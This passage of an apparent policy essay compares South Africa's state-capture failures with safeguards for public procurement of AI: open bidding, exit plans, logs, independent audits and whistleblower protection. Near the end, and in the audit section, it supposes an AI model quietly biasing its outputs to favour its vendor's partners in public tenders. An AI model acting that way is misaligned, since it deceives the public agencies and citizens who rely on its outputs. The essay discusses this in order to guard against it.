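South Africa still had no such agency in August 2026. The Public Procurement Act of 2024 instead created an office inside the National Treasury to set standards, advise and monitor. The law was still not in force more than two years after Ramaphosa signed it (Grange, 2026, *No procurement watchdog body yet, four years past State Capture report*). An office inside a ministry answers to a minister, and Zuma eventually replaced the ministers who resisted him, although the Treasury did resist capture better than most institutions. The government can also argue that another agency would compete for scarce investigators.

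The government's anti-corruption council has proposed a permanent, independent body to protect the public interest. In September 2026 the justice minister, Mmamoloko Kubayi, was still inviting views on what form an anti-corruption agency should take.

### Why repair is slower than capture

Breaking up an investigative team takes less time than building one. Bain's review of SARS lasted about six weeks, but an investigator needs years of experience to follow money through a dozen companies.

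The prosecutors were also weakened. The NPA's *NDPP Handover Report* (2026), by the departing chief prosecutor, Shamila Batohi, describes specialist skills "hollowed out" by 2019 and only partly rebuilt since. She was assessing her own seven years in charge, so she had reason to stress how bad things were at the start. But PARI's independent assessment supports her on staffing. In May 2025 the corruption directorate had only about 20 investigators of its own and borrowed others. The Commission had employed more investigators, and they were more experienced. The directorate also loses staff to better-paid jobs, because the justice minister sets its salaries.

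Convicting someone also takes far more proof than dismissing them. Zuma could remove Nene without giving a true reason, but prosecutors have to prove each charge beyond reasonable doubt. They cannot simply reuse the Commission's work, because the rules bar them from using a witness's self-incriminating answers against that witness. The South African government puts the Commission's digital evidence at around a petabyte (a million gigabytes). In the first Nulane trial, an investigator testified that nobody could tell where the money went after it mixed with other funds in the account of Islandsite, a Gupta company.

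Wealthy defendants can delay the start of a trial for years by challenging one procedural decision after another. South Africans call this the "Stalingrad" strategy, and Batohi listed it among the prosecutors' ten greatest risks. Other suspects disappear. The NPA's *State capture accused pleads guilty* describes a man who laundered payments from Transnet and evaded arrest for six years, until police caught him trying to cross into Botswana.

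People who benefited from weak law enforcement have little reason to help rebuild it, and some remain in or near power. The Madlanga Commission, a newer inquiry into the police and courts, has heard evidence that organised crime controls parts of the police. Kubayi has called law enforcement agencies "captured". If that is right, some of the people who should be investigating the Gupta years have reasons to avoid scrutiny themselves.

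Complex fraud cases are slow everywhere, so not all of the delay is due to capture. But Malaysia moved faster. Najib Razak lost power in May 2018, a court convicted him in July 2020, and he went to prison in 2022. Malaysian prosecutors had two advantages that South African prosecutors lacked with the Guptas. Najib had stayed in the country, and American investigators had already traced much of the 1MDB money.

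### Safeguards for buying AI

Because repair takes so long, an agency that buys AI has good reason to protect itself before it signs a contract. Each safeguard below addresses a failure in the South African case or in the newer cases of dependence on suppliers. The ratings are judgements, and nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary contracts rather than AI contracts.

| Safeguard | Failure it answers | Evidence that it works |
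|---|---|---|
| Open bidding | Transnet bought locomotives from China South Rail without a tender. | Fairly good |
| Published contracts | The public learned the terms for military AI only after the deals were done. | Moderate |
| Tested exit plan | Eskom kept extending its T-Systems contract. | Weak |
| In-house expertise | SARS lost the people who had built its computer systems. | Moderate |
| Access to logs | Neotel's auditor could not see the books of Homix. | Weak |
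| Independent audit | KPMG accepted a family wedding as a business expense. | Strong, if the auditor is truly independent |
| Protected whistleblowing | The people who leaked the Gupta emails had to leave the country. | Good for tips, weaker for protection laws |

### Open bidding and published contracts

*Lights on the Shadows of Public Procurement* (Bauhr, Czibik and colleagues, 2020) examined more than three million European public contracts. Tenders that disclosed more information carried a lower risk of corruption, measured mainly by how often only one company bid. Information published before the award accounted for most of the difference, probably because competitors could use it to bid or complain. This is a correlation, and honest agencies may publish more. But it suggests that an agency should publish its requirements and scoring rules early, and not rely on releasing the signed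 contract later.

For AI, the competition should also cover the price after any trial period. An agency comparing offers of $1 and 47 cents can't tell from them what it will pay once its staff depend on the product.

Publishing the signed contract still matters when it sets policy, such as the score at which a benefits office investigates a claimant. Britain has required public bodies to publish most contracts worth more than £5 million since February 2025, with exceptions for matters such as national security. Those exceptions would probably cover contracts for much of the military AI that caused the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

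### Exit plans and expertise

American and European rules now address lock-in. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to write AI contracts that let them move their data and models, pass on knowledge to their staff and see clear prices. The instruction does not cover national security systems, so it would not have helped the Pentagon replace Claude in Maven. The EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to switch supplier with two months' notice since September 2025. Suppliers will have to stop charging for the switch itself in January 2027.

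These rules make it cheaper to move data, but an agency still has to find out whether a new model does its work properly. It can test this in advance by running a rival's model on a sample of old cases once a year and recording the errors, time and cost. The benefits office in the earlier example faced a switching cost of £3 million, so over a three-year contract its vendor could charge up to £3 million a year against a rival's £2 million. If the annual tests cut the switching cost to £2 million, that limit falls to about £2.67 million a year (2 + 2 ÷ 3). The office could then save up to £1 million over the contract, so the tests are worth running if they cost less than that in total.

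There is little direct evidence on such rehearsals, and the Pentagon's replacement of Claude was a single, very well-funded case.

There is more evidence for employing skilled buyers. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, compared what Russian public bodies paid for the same goods. Differences between the officials and organisations doing the buying accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in price. AI services are harder to compare than standard goods such as medicine, so skill probably matters even more. But expertise does not protect an agency whose leaders take part in the capture, as at SARS, which had many experts in 2014 until Moyane removed them.

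### Logs and outside audits

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those that help decide who gets public benefits, to record their activity automatically. Organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them until December 2027.

Keeping logs for six months is a useful minimum but too short for detecting capture. Parliament first heard about the Guptas in 2011, and the Commission was still examining records from those years a decade later. An agency should keep its logs for years and require the vendor to preserve the versions of the model that produced them. The evidence for this comes from individual cases. In one, sub-postmasters sued the Post Office over the Horizon accounting system and won with the help of Fujitsu's list of known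 errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted handing over.

Researchers have tested audits in experiments. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes a trial in about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. Telling villages they would certainly be audited, rather than leaving the chance at 4 per cent, reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported false readings just below the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work, the reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less.

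This is a reason for caution about the audits AI companies have recently accepted. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies will hire their own auditors, much as the factories in Gujarat did. An audit of a company's general safety controls could also miss a slight bias in one town's housing system.

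The audits could still be valuable if the auditors have to report serious problems to someone outside the company. Deloitte reported its concerns about Neotel because the law required it to. A public agency can also hire its own auditors to run the paired tests that would reveal a preference for the vendor's partners.

European law will not fill this gap soon, because the AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Since December 2025, the US budget office has required federal contracts for language models to demand "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". This could discourage vendors from biasing answers for their own benefit, but it also gives the government a say in what counts as neutral, which is a weakness if the captor is a politician.

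### Protecting people who speak up

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found in its 2024 survey that tips had exposed 43 per cent of the workplace frauds it studied, more than any other method, and that employees provided over half of the tips. The Gupta case fits that pattern. The evidence that legal protection makes people more willing to come forward is weaker, partly because nobody can count those who stay silent.

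South African law did not protect whistleblowers well. In 2021 gunmen killed Babita Deokaran, a health official in Gauteng who had questioned suspicious payments. More than four years after the Commission recommended stronger protection, the government has introduced a bill that would offer whistleblowers confidentiality, legal aid and access to witness protection.

A whistleblower law that protects only civil servants would not cover an AI vendor's employees, who are the most likely to know about a hidden bias. European whistleblower rules protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, including companies' employees. California has protected some staff at leading AI companies since January 2026, but mainly when they report catastrophic risks, so an engineer who discovered that a model was quietly favouring the vendor's partners in public tenders might not be covered. An agency can partly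 close this gap through its contract, by giving the vendor's staff a confidential way to contact the agency's auditors and barring the vendor from punishing anyone who uses it.
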